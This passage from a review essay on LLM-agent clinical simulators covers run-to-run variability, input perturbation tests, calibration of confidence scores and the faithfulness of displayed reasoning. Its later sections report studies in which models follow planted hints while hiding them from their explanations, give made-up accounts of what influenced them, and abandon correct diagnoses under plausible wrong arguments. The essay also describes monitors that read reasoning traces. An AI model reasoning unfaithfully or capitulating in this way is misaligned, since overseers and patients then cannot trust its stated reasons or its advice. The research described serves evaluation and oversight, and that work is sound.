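Language models usually give somewhat different outputs when run again on the same input. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for agents that place medical orders in a test version of a hospital record system. They gave 50 tasks to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran each task five times per model at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total. Both models are about as small as the one behind Organ-Agents.

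At a temperature of 0.7, Llama placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between identical runs. Some differences were technical, such as sending an order to the wrong address. But in 28 tasks the clinical content changed, such as the test, the recorded value or the dose, and in 26 some runs placed an order while others placed none. At a temperature of 0.05, the orders differed in 11 of 21 tasks, but the clinical content did not change in any of them. These models failed most of the tasks, so the study mainly shows that weak agents fail inconsistently; stronger agents may be more consistent.

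Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, and on the team's own computer it made the output fully repeatable. But when other requests were running on the same machine, 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one answer over 20 identical calls. This happens because the machine processes requests in groups, and the grouping affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026), a study of software that removes names from clinical notes, describes how one different fragment early in a long output can change everything after it. In a simulator, a small difference can also grow from one forecast to the next.

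Some programs let the user fix the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. This makes a run easier to reproduce, but Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that five runs with one seed are a single draw repeated five times. A clinician who fixes the seed will see no variation between runs and may wrongly conclude that the simulator always responds the same way to the same input.

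Without repeat runs on the same input, researchers can easily attribute changes to an edit that would have happened anyway. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o mini at temperature zero was about 24% of the number of runs when the input stayed the same, and 57% when the input varied. The second figure alone would therefore overstate the effect of varying the input. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer whether or not the input varied. These figures count any difference in the text, so two answers that give the same advice in different words count as distinct.

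### Testing a diagnosis by altering the evidence

Medical students learn to ask how a diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this question in a team of agents that diagnoses patients from written case descriptions. Each agent plays a medical specialist, picks out the findings behind its diagnosis and edits them, for example by negating, removing or weakening one. The program then measures how far the probability of the diagnosis falls. If appendicitis has a probability of 0.80 with the patient's original symptoms and 0.35 without the abdominal pain, the "Counterfactual Probability Gap" is 0.45.

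With Llama-3.1-8B, the probability fell after 79%, 85% and 90% of edits in three sets of cases. These figures exclude the strongest responses, in which the edit changed the agent's diagnosis. In a comparison on 30 cases, the full system diagnosed 43% correctly, against 23% without the editing step. This difference of six cases is encouraging but could easily shrink in a larger test.

The fall in probability may not show that the agents found the evidence that mattered. In one set of cases, negating a finding lowered the probability of the diagnosis by a median of 0.41. Intensifying a finding also lowered it, by 0.26, although stronger evidence for a diagnosis should make it more likely. Perhaps the agents intensified findings that pointed to another disease, or perhaps almost any edit made the model less confident. Editing some findings unrelated to the diagnosis would have helped distinguish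 these explanations.

Clinicians may still find the method useful. Two physicians compared 12 pairs of explanations, each with one from the team and one from a single model. They preferred the team's explanation in 67% of their judgments and the single model's in 17%. But the method requires the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide. It also tests an existing diagnosis rather than forecasting what happens to a patient whose findings really change.

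### Wording and labels that should not matter

Several studies have made the kind of edit that You and colleagues left out. The largest comparison with physicians is by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They rewrote patients' cases by swapping or removing gender, making the language more colorful, or making the patient sound unsure. This gave 6,232 versions. Five language models and ten physicians then judged whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. They collected 226,191 model responses and 7,356 physician judgments.

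On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The correct answer was defined as the majority view of three physicians. Colorful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. The team ran each model three times per case and took the majority answer, which removes some of the variation between runs.

GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and could have accidentally changed the medical facts. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite. All five models still lost accuracy, from 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B to 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B; GPT-4o lost 3.6. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but choosing cases this way almost guaranteed that. The models are a few generations old, so current ones could be more stable.

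Rewording the input can change the advice for more patients than the change in accuracy suggests. If it turns ten right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right among 100 patients, accuracy falls by only 2 points, but 18 patients get different advice. The number of patients whose advice changes matters more to someone overseeing a simulator than the drop in accuracy.

Experiments can also change the format of the input. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) includes patient cases rewritten as a conversation or as a summary of one. It covers 800 versions of patient cases, with 28,800 readings by models and 7,200 by humans. Its instruction for gender edits, to swap the gender "making no other changes", is a good example for anyone designing a test.

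Labels for social groups can have much larger effects. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Each case had 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarizes the study, the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often when the patient had an LGBTQIA+ label. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* describes similar problems in three Chinese models, one of which gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication.

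All these models gave advice on written cases. A simulator that reads columns of numbers and has been fine-tuned on thousands of charts may be much less sensitive to style. The nearest evidence comes from diabetes. *It's All in the Way You Say It* (2026) used general language models to predict high and low blood sugar after meals. Their performance depended strongly on how the prompt presented the glucose data, and adding facts about insulin, food and exercise did not reliably improve it. Organ-Agents also receives a written description of the patient, which sometimes says where the patient lives. Nobody has published a test of whether that detail affects its forecasts.

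### A procedure for testing input edits

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they cannot check a program's individual outputs. They change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and look for cases where it does not. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes 12 such tests for intensive care. For example, a fall in mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg should not lower the predicted risk of deterioration, and changing the race field should not affect the sepsis prediction.

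A clinician could follow a procedure based on the same idea before relying on an edited forecast. The procedure covers edits made before a run starts, but not changes to an agent's messages partway through.

1. Run the unedited input 20 times, and note the average forecast and how much it varies.
2. Make an edit that should change nothing, and run that version 20 times.
3. Make an edit with a known effect, and check both the direction and the size of the response.
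4. Repeat the third step at several doses.
5. Ask the open question, again with 20 runs for each option.

If the simulator fails the second or third step, there is little point in going on to the fifth.

**An edit that should change nothing** needs to be chosen with some care. Rewording the sentence about where the patient lives would be a good choice, but changing the patient's sex would not, because sex affects the normal range of several blood tests. In their pilot study of 61 patients, Wu and colleagues counted it as a failure if swapping the sex changed a model's prediction of heart disease, and found failures in 28 to 87% of cases. But sex is a risk factor for heart disease, so some of those changes may have been correct.

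The clinician should also decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, because finding no clear difference does not show that the forecasts agree. Suppose simulated blood pressure has a standard deviation of 5 mmHg between runs, and a shift of 2 mmHg would matter. The clinician would need about 50 runs of each version to rule out a shift that large, even if the two averages were identical.

Forecasters trained on patient records tend to fail when tested against a **known effect**. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested glucose forecasters, none of them language models, against the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes. The simulator can run the same virtual person twice with different insulin doses, so the correct response to a change in dose is known. The team multiplied the background dose of insulin by between 0 and 4. Several forecasters predicted the wrong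 direction of change in more than 90% of cases. They had been trained on data from an automatic pump that gives more insulin when glucose is rising, so they had learned to treat more insulin as a sign of higher glucose.

Ordinary accuracy scores barely revealed a problem. The forecaster DLinear cannot use insulin records when it predicts glucose, yet its typical error an hour ahead in one group of real patients was 23.1 mg/dL, compared with 22.0 for the best model.

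Checking only the direction of the response isn't enough. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, tested a glucose forecaster whose training included a set of physiological equations. The forecaster passed a median of 85% of tests with extra insulin and 100% with extra carbohydrate, but an unchanged forecast also counted as a pass. DLinear, which ignores insulin, would therefore score 100% on the insulin test. Zhang and colleagues recognized this weakness and also measured the size of the response.

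In sepsis, the clinician could check that the simulator predicts a rise in blood pressure after norepinephrine. A failed check can also point to a fault in the data. In the pilot study by Wu and colleagues, the researchers made a sign of poor blood supply on the heart tracing more pronounced, and three models predicted a lower risk of heart disease in 77 to 87% of cases. When three models make the same basic mistake, the clinician should check whether someone coded the outcome backwards.

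The edited record must also be internally consistent. Hospital records often include a total that converts all vasopressors into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. If the clinician adds norepinephrine but leaves that total at zero, the simulator receives contradictory information. In *Intervention Granularity Matters*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend recalculating such totals and editing settings together when staff normally record them together. They tested grouped edits at 1,019 points where a patient went onto a ventilator, using Clin-JEPA, a model that reads each hour's treatments as text. Copying a full group of ventilator settings from a similar patient moved the model's internal forecast by about 5 to 7%, compared with 3 to 4% for a single setting. The larger response shows that the model responds differently to the two edits, but it could still be wrong about what the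 ventilator does.

**Varying the dose** can show that an apparent response is noise. Doubling a small dose should not usually reverse its effect, and a dose of zero should give the unedited forecast. The response need not be linear, since extra fluid may help less and less, so the clinician should write down the expected pattern before running the test. The simulator behind SepsisAgent would have failed this test in the printed example, where the medium dose of fluid led to far more urine than either the low or the very high dose.

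These experiments require many runs. On four data-center processors, Vital Trace with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 42 to 51 seconds per simulated step. At that speed, 40 six-hour simulations with half-hour steps would take about six hours to run one after another. Smaller models and parallel runs would be much faster, but it would still make sense for developers to complete the first four steps of the procedure in advance, on many patients, and publish the results. The clinician would then need to repeat only a few checks for the patient at hand.

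To test the effect of more fluid on the man with pneumonia, a single pair of runs gave 63 mmHg without it and 68 mmHg with it. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 mmHg, two runs of the same unedited input will differ by at least 5 mmHg almost half the time, so that pair provides almost no evidence about the fluid's effect.

Suppose the clinician now runs each version 20 times, and the averages are 63 and 66. The standard error of the difference is 5 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 1.6 mmHg. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 3 ± 3.1, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect on the forecast to a rise of 6 mmHg. The number of runs makes a large difference:

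| Runs of each version | 95% interval for a difference of 3 mmHg |
|---|---|
| 1 | −10.9 to 16.9 |
| 5 | −3.2 to 9.2 |
| 20 | −0.1 to 6.1 |
| 80 | 1.5 to 4.5 |

The table treats the standard deviation of 5 as known, since nobody can estimate it from one run. The clinician should look at the individual runs as well as the averages. If the pressure collapses in 2 of the 20 runs with fluid, that may matter more than a 3 mmHg rise in the mean.

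These intervals measure only the simulator's own variation, so they show how precisely the clinician knows its average answer. That average may still be wrong because of confounding or, as Fan and colleagues add, because the treatment records are incomplete. With 2,000 runs of each version, the interval would narrow to between 2.7 and 3.3 mmHg. If fluid would in fact do nothing for this man's blood pressure, the extra runs would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

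## Whether the displayed reasoning explains the forecast

Repeated runs show how a forecast responds to an edit, but a busy clinician is more likely to read the screen than to run 40 simulations. A simulator's interface can display three things that look like reasoning:

- **Text passed between agents**, such as the Analyzer's summary in Organ-Agents or the rules that Vital Trace selects. Another agent receives this text as input, so it can affect the forecast.
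- **A self-assigned score**, such as the confidence value beside each forecast in Organ-Agents.
- **A rationale**, meaning prose that gives reasons for a forecast. A model can write a convincing rationale that played no part in producing the number.

### What the text between agents contributes

Chang and colleagues measured how much each block of text in the prompts matters by removing one block at a time and recalculating the mean squared error:

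| Text removed | Agent that lost it | Largest reported rises in error |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the patient | Organ agent | Circulation 0.150 to 0.179, kidneys 0.124 to 0.152 |
| Drug record | Organ agent | Immune system 0.132 to 0.155, circulation 0.150 to 0.170 |
| Drug record | Correlator | Circulation 0.150 to 0.166, kidneys 0.124 to 0.140 |
| Analyzer's summary | Correlator | Immune system 0.132 to 0.146, metabolism 0.126 to 0.139, blood 0.128 to 0.138 |
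| Log of earlier adjustments | Compensator | Circulation 0.150 to 0.157, breathing 0.114 to 0.117 |

The Analyzer's summary improves the forecast slightly on average. Removing it raises the squared error for the immune system by 11%, so the typical miss grows by about 5%. If the errors are in standard deviations, and white cell counts have a standard deviation of 8 thousand per microliter, the typical miss would grow from about 2.9 to 3.1 thousand per microliter.

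A clinician can't tell from these averages whether the summary affected the forecast for the patient on the screen. The rise of 0.014 could mean that the summary lowers the error by that amount for every patient, or that among 100 patients it lowers the error by 0.10 for 30, raises it by 0.10 for 16 and makes no difference for the other 54.

It is also unclear which part of the summary helps. In the printed case, the Correlator receives measurements from 7.5 to 10 hours, but the summary goes back to 4.5 hours. The benefit may come from the older readings rather than from labels like "rise" and "fall". The team could test this by giving the Correlator the older readings as plain numbers. Some of the increase in error may also occur because removing any block of text can disturb an agent that learned to expect it. Chang and colleagues do not mention retraining the agents without that text.

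A clinician or developer can test whether the summary affected a single patient's forecast by rerunning one step several times with the summary and several times without it, then comparing the variables that the Correlator selects. If the selections are the same, the summary had no effect on that forecast, however sensible it looks.

The modular design does let reviewers rule out some direct influences on a forecast, because an organ agent gets current readings from other organs only through its prompt. The respiratory agent's prompt for the woman in the appendix does not include her hemoglobin, so that reading cannot have directly affected the forecast of her breathing at that step. If a single model took in the whole chart, nobody could rule this out by reading its output.

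### Checking a confidence score

A score is calibrated if it matches what happens, on average, among the forecasts that receive it. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days, it should rain on about 70 of them. In Organ-Agents, where the score is meant to equal e^(−d) for an error of size d, the check has to use that quantity:

1. Take forecasts for patients who were not in the training data, and group them by score, for example from 0.85 to 0.95.
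2. Calculate e^(−d) for each forecast from its actual error.
3. Compare the average of these values with the average score in the group. If the scores average 0.90 and the calculated values average 0.75, the agent is overconfident.

Converting a score back into an expected error gives too low a figure whenever errors vary. If half of a group's forecasts are exactly right and half have an error of 1, the ideal score for the group is the average of 1 and 0.37, or about 0.68. That score converts back to an error of 0.38, but the group's average error is 0.5.

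A useful score should be calibrated, and forecasts scored below the 0.8 threshold should have clearly larger errors than those above it. An agent that gave every forecast 0.85 could be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone find the bad forecasts.

Filled-in laboratory values can distort a calibration test. The woman's second oxygen forecast repeated her last result with a confidence of 0.99. If the value on file was also filled in with that result, the test would count that confidence as justified, even if the actual oxygen pressure in her blood had changed by 20 mmHg. The team should therefore check calibration only against new measurements, and should report it separately for early and late steps, because late forecasts build on simulated values.

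Chang and colleagues call one term of their training formula a calibration constraint, but they report no comparison of confidence scores with errors in held-out patients. A training target does not guarantee that the scores will be right for new patients. The team could check this with its existing data, because 4,509 patients, 24 steps and 69 measured variables give up to 7.5 million scored forecasts. The Tianjin hospitals would provide a harder test, because errors rose there and the scores should have dropped in response.

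### When a rationale could matter

The printed outputs of Organ-Agents contain no rationales, so developers who wanted to display rationales would have to add them. A language model writes from beginning to end, so a rationale that comes after the forecast cannot have shaped it. The rationale could still influence the forecast for the next half hour if the software copied it into the next prompt.

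A rationale written before the forecast can shape it, but may not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long chains of reasoning must pass through the visible text, because a model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing anything down. On an easier task, the model may not need the text. The online post *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* distinguishes reasoning as computation from reasoning as rationalization, where the text merely justifies the output.

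Forecasting the next half hour is probably one of the easier tasks. Chang and colleagues compared base models and found that medical models trained to reason at length did not consistently forecast better than their ordinary counterparts. If a model can forecast equally well without written reasoning, there is little reason to assume that its rationale shows how it produced the forecast. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

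Asking a model to explain itself afterwards may not reveal what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted text in a model's reasoning that led it to leave an expected item out of its answer. When they asked why the item was missing, the model gave vague or made-up explanations that did not reveal the planted text's effect.

Research on faithfulness began outside medicine. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their explanations. Barez, Wu and colleagues review this and later work in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). They also used GPT-4o to classify papers from 2024 and 2025 that involve written reasoning. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on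 that reasoning as an account of how the model worked.

Recent medical studies have tested faithfulness by altering the reasoning or the evidence behind it, by planting a hint, and by comparing stated influences with actual ones. They all use exam questions, and none tests a simulator.

### Altering the reasoning or the evidence

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. In one experiment they changed a clinical detail in the question, such as the patient's age, the presence of a symptom or the severity of a disease. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug as before.

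Across the 11 models whose reasoning the team could read, 73% of cases showed no sign of the change in either the reasoning or the answer. The rate was 94% for Qwen2.5-7B, which comes from an earlier generation of the model family behind Organ-Agents, and 51% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length.

These percentages probably make the reasoning look worse than it is. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in almost all of them. If changing a patient's age doesn't change the right answer, a short and honest explanation might well leave age out.

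The team's other experiments avoid this problem. The team cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, or replaced a key word, and had the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. Asking for written reasoning also brought no gain over asking for the answer directly, which did better by a median of 0.4 points.

The models could still see the intact question before the damaged reasoning, so they could have solved the problem afresh. Accuracy can also stay stable if some answers change from right to wrong while others change from wrong to right. Even so, the results suggest that these models, most of them small, did not need their written reasoning to answer exam questions. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not determine the answer. This is a weaker charge than calling it unfaithful,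 which would mean that it also misdescribes what does determine the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three larger commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out the quoted words in the question, one quotation at a time, and asked it again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

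A low figure does not show that the quoted evidence was irrelevant. In one question, a baby has repeated infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, all signs of the same rare disease. A doctor would probably make the diagnosis even if the line about the hair were removed, but would still be right to cite the hair when the line was included.

All three models became slightly less accurate when steps were removed, yet Afolabi and colleagues also conclude from their own data that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. The discrepancy arises because they compare two rates with very different denominators. For ChatGPT-5, the published figures imply that removals made about 5% of the right answers wrong and corrected about 33% of the wrong ones. But the model started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so on average removals made 4 or 5 answers wrong and corrected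 2 or 3.

### Planting a hint

The hint test gives clearer results because the researchers know what pushed the model toward its answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases and the other two models' almost never did, yet Claude followed the hint about as often as they did.

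Clinical records can mislead a model in the same way. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, give the example of a diagnostic error that staff copy from one note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. They added either a made-up clinical claim or a bare assertion of the wrong answer to 8,627 questions. On a subset of 1,153, they also checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence:

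| Model | Chose the wrong answer after a false claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Final response omitted the claim | Final response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

Some omissions are harmless, because a response need not mention a sentence that didn't affect it. But among the responses that didn't mention a bare assertion, between 61 and 88% had adopted the planted wrong answer. Each model gave the planted answer without mentioning its source in more than half of all its responses to an assertion.

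The source of the assertion also mattered. GPT-5.4 chose the planted answer 71 percentage points more often than usual when the sentence cited an authority, but only 4 points more often when it cited the patient.

The two open models also display a reasoning trace, the working they write before the final response. Across both models, the trace mentioned the added sentence 81 to 98% of the time, far more often than the final response did. A clinician who can read only the final response may therefore miss a warning in the trace.

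A trace can carry the hint's influence even if it never mentions the hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from the DeepSeek model, cut them off at different points, and attached the beginnings to the original question without the hint. They then had the model finish each one 30 times. When the hint had been a false claim, the first third of a typical trace was enough to make the model choose the wrong answer half the time. When it had been a bare assertion, this took almost three quarters of the trace. In these cases, the written reasoning shaped the answer but left out an important cause of it.

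Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. An explanation may omit one influence and still describe others correctly. A model can also follow a hint easily, without writing out any steps, so the test may reveal little about harder problems.

### Comparing stated and actual influences

The most useful method for a simulator comes from *Walk the Talk?* (2025). The researchers alter one piece of information in a question at a time and measure how much the answer changes. They compare this with how much influence the model's explanations attribute to the same information. A high faithfulness score means the explanations emphasize the information that actually changes the answer.

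On 30 MedQA questions, with 50 responses to each, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, but the 90% interval was wide, from 0.18 to 0.77. On one example question, GPT-4o scored 0.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27. A negative score means that the explanation tended to emphasize the less influential information. Clinical test results often had a large effect on the answers, but the influence attributed to them in the explanations varied widely. Because these models are now old and the sample is small, the method is more useful than the scores.

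Suppose a simulator forecasts a mean arterial pressure of 63 mmHg for the man with pneumonia, and its rationale cites his rising lactate. To test the rationale, a developer changes the lactate to a normal value and reruns the simulation 20 times. The average forecast moves by only 0.2 mmHg, whereas raising his last measured pressure by 5 mmHg moves it by 4 mmHg. The simulator is mostly carrying the last pressure forward, so the rationale makes the forecast sound more medically reasoned than it is. A clinician could still learn something true about the patient from the remark about lactate, but should not take it as the reason for the forecast.

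### Finding errors with incomplete reasoning

Written reasoning can be useful to an overseer even when it is not a full explanation. Barez and colleagues distinguish several kinds of failure. Sometimes a model makes a mistake in its working but later uses the correct value without comment. A careful reader can spot this from the text alone, and the answer may still be right. Sometimes the model takes a shortcut that the text omits, which leaves the text incomplete but not false. In the most misleading case, the model starts from a hinted answer and invents the steps to reach it. For example, a model given 4 as the answer to a trigonometry problem made up arithmetic that led to 4.

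A simulator's rationale could conceal an error in the same way. If the respiratory agent relied on the woman's old cuff reading, it might write that her blood pressure was stable. That would match the prompt and sound reasonable, so a clinician who read only that sentence would have no reason to look for the lower arterial pressure. The unedited rows of numbers would be more helpful because they include both pressures.

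Linzmayer and Elhadad measured how much seeing the reasoning helps an overseer. A smaller language model, GPT-4.1-mini, read either the reasoning trace or the final response and estimated whether something other than the clinical evidence had corrupted the decision. They set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged 5% of the decisions made without a hint. With the traces of gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1-mini caught 46% of the corrupted decisions, and 78% after the researchers described what corrupted reasoning tends to look like. With final responses, it never caught more than 32%.

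The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers tested the description on the same data they used to write it. But even the 46% is evidence that reading the reasoning can reveal errors that do not appear in the final response. In a simulator, though, a 12-hour run contains 216 organ forecasts, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 11 false alarms even if nothing had gone wrong.

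## Experiments that correct agents during a run

A clinician who spots an error in a running simulation still has to correct it. In a simulator made of agents, a correction can enter at five places:

- **A measured value:** deleting the old cuff reading, so that only the arterial pressure remains in the prompt.
- **An agent's summary:** changing "steady" urine output to "halved".
- **The chosen variables:** dropping cholesterol from the Correlator's selection and adding hemoglobin.
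- **A forecast value:** raising a simulated blood pressure that looks too low.
- **A decision to stop:** ending the run because its output no longer makes sense, as when SepsisAgent's simulator produced a negative liver enzyme level.

The effect of a correction depends on which agents read the corrected text. In Organ-Agents, only the Correlator reads a corrected summary. A corrected selection of variables affects one organ's forecast for one half hour, and then the Correlator selects again. A corrected value lasts longer because each organ agent's prompt contains the last six values. The value stays in the prompt for three hours, and after that it matters only through the forecasts that the agent made during those hours.

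Correcting a single value can leave an implausible history, as some input edits do. If the simulated pressures run 62, 60, 58, 56, 54, 52 and the clinician changes the last one to 60, the agent receives a record of a steady fall followed by a sudden recovery. It would be better to rerun the simulation from where the fall began.

### How long a correction lasts

Suppose a simulator forecasts the blood pressure of the man with pneumonia for six hours, in 12 half-hour steps. Each step keeps 90% of the previous error and adds 1 mmHg:

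error after this step = 0.9 × error after the last step + 1

The error starts at zero and grows to 1, 1.9, 2.7 and so on, reaching 7.2 mmHg after 12 steps. A clinician who resets it to zero at step 6 removes the error that has built up so far but not its cause, so it grows again:

| Correction | Error at step 12 (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 |
| Reset the error to zero at step 6 | 4.7 |
| Reset it at steps 3, 6 and 9 | 2.7 |
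| Stop the extra 1 mmHg per step after step 6, without a reset | 2.5 |
| Reset at step 6 and stop the extra 1 mmHg | 0 |

One correction does not repair a biased model. If each step kept only half of the previous error, the error at step 12 would be about 2.0 mmHg with or without the reset at step 6. Wrong corrections fade at the same rate as right ones. If the clinician raises an accurate forecast by 5 mmHg at step 6 and each step keeps 90% of the error, the forecast is still 2.7 mmHg too high at step 12.

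The example also assumes that the clinician knows the true pressure three hours ahead. In practice, a clinician can reset the error only when a real measurement arrives, as in the test where EHRWorld received the patient's actual results after each step. Before that, a correction replaces the program's prediction with the clinician's.

### Hints at "fault points"

In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone steers a team of medical agents partway through a case. The agents simulated consultations, not physiology, so the results concern diagnoses.

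Five agents, all using GPT-4.1, worked through 214 cases based on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent for ten turns, requested results from a measurement agent, and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five turns. The fifth agent wrote the hints. The cases are hard. In *AgentClinic*, which supplied some of the prompts, GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of similar cases correctly and three physicians averaged 54%.

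The doctor agent gave its best diagnosis after every turn. Liu and colleagues compared each diagnosis with the previous one using cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. They called a turn a "fault point" if its similarity score was in the lowest tenth, which meant the diagnosis had suddenly changed. The fifth agent then inserted a hint, such as a suggestion to consider dermatology and, more specifically, skin cysts.

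The table gives the percentage of correct final diagnoses in the main experiments:

| Experiment | Cases | No hint | Correct hint | Correct, with reasons | Wrong hint | Wrong, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Probably 50 | 50 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Hint while questioning the patient | 25 | 60 | 60 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Hint while consulting the specialist | 25 | 60 | 60 | 52 | 40 | 48 |
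| Hints in both phases | 25 | 60 | 76 | 60 | 40 | 36 |
| Hints at three fault points | 25 | 19 | 56 | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Fault points where the diagnosis was far from the truth | 21 | 19 | 33 | 57 | 29 | 29 |
| Hint at a fixed time, naming only a specialty | 1,061 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 27 | 30 |

The abstract and the 2025 workshop abstract both report a gain of up to 40% from correct hints and a loss of up to 6% from wrong or biased ones. Neither figure matches the main comparison, where the largest gain was 10 points and the largest loss was 2 points.

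The 40% probably comes from one of the two rows with a 19% baseline. With three fault points, accuracy appears to rise by 41 percentage points, from 19 to 60%, but 19% is impossible with 25 cases because each case is worth 4 points. The baseline seems to belong to the next row, where 4 of 21 cases is 19%. Those 21 cases were unusually hard because the team picked ones where the working diagnosis was far from the truth. Correct hints with reasons raised the number of right answers from 4 to 12, a gain of 38 points. Wrong hints also raised it, from 4 to 6, so some of the gain did not depend on the hint being correct.

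The 6% loss matches a separate experiment on 50 cases, in which the hints combined a wrong suggestion with a cognitive bias. An overconfident hint lowered accuracy from 50 to 44%, or three cases. The abstract omits the much larger loss in the second row, where wrong hints cut accuracy from 60 to 32%, or seven of 25 cases. Correct hints at the same stage gained at most one case. The samples are small, but they do not suggest that wrong hints do little harm.

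A language model that knew the correct diagnosis wrote the "human" hints, without any human involvement. It was instructed not to name the diagnosis, but it could come very close to doing so. The hint about skin cysts, for example, was for a patient with an epidermoid cyst, which is a skin cyst. A clinician at the bedside doesn't already know the diagnosis, so the gains from correct hints probably overstate how much a clinician's hints would help.

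The transcripts suggest that a wrong hint does the most harm when it is plausible. The doctor agent ignored three suggestions of diabetes in a patient with a rectal mass and bleeding. But after a hint about abdominal tumors in another case, it asked a series of questions about them and missed a child's Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder.

It is also unclear whether fault points are the best moments for a correction. Hints at a fixed time had much smaller effects, but they were also less specific and were given in different cases. A fairer test would give the same hint at a fault point and at a random turn of the same case.

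A simulator could flag sudden changes in its forecasts in the same way, without needing the right answer. This check would miss an agent that keeps repeating an old value, because the forecast doesn't change.

### Agents that accept or refuse a correction

The doctor agent could reject Liu and colleagues' hints, which were only advice. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied whether single language models accept or reject advice, using 61 published case records and 21 configurations of eight models. Expert reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models could copy the diagnosis from the expert's list. Reasoning that lacked the correct diagnosis lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and by 29.8 for GPT-4o.

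The team then argued with the models about their chosen diagnosis:

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis after a correct argument | Abandoned the right diagnosis after a plausible wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% |

An agent that accepts every correction is easy to correct but adds no check on the clinician. Suppose a clinician and a model disagree on 100 patients, and the clinician is right on 60 and the model on the other 40. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would end up with the right answer for 61 patients, GPT-5 without extended reasoning for 74, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning for 54. If the clinician were right on 90, GPT-4o would do best, but only because it defers to the clinician.

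Telling the model how confident the clinician is may help. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to bad reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning. A simulator could ask for a confidence level with each correction. If the clinician overwrites a forecast value instead of giving advice, the program cannot reject the change, so it should at least keep its own forecast next to the clinician's.

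### Replaying a run from the middle

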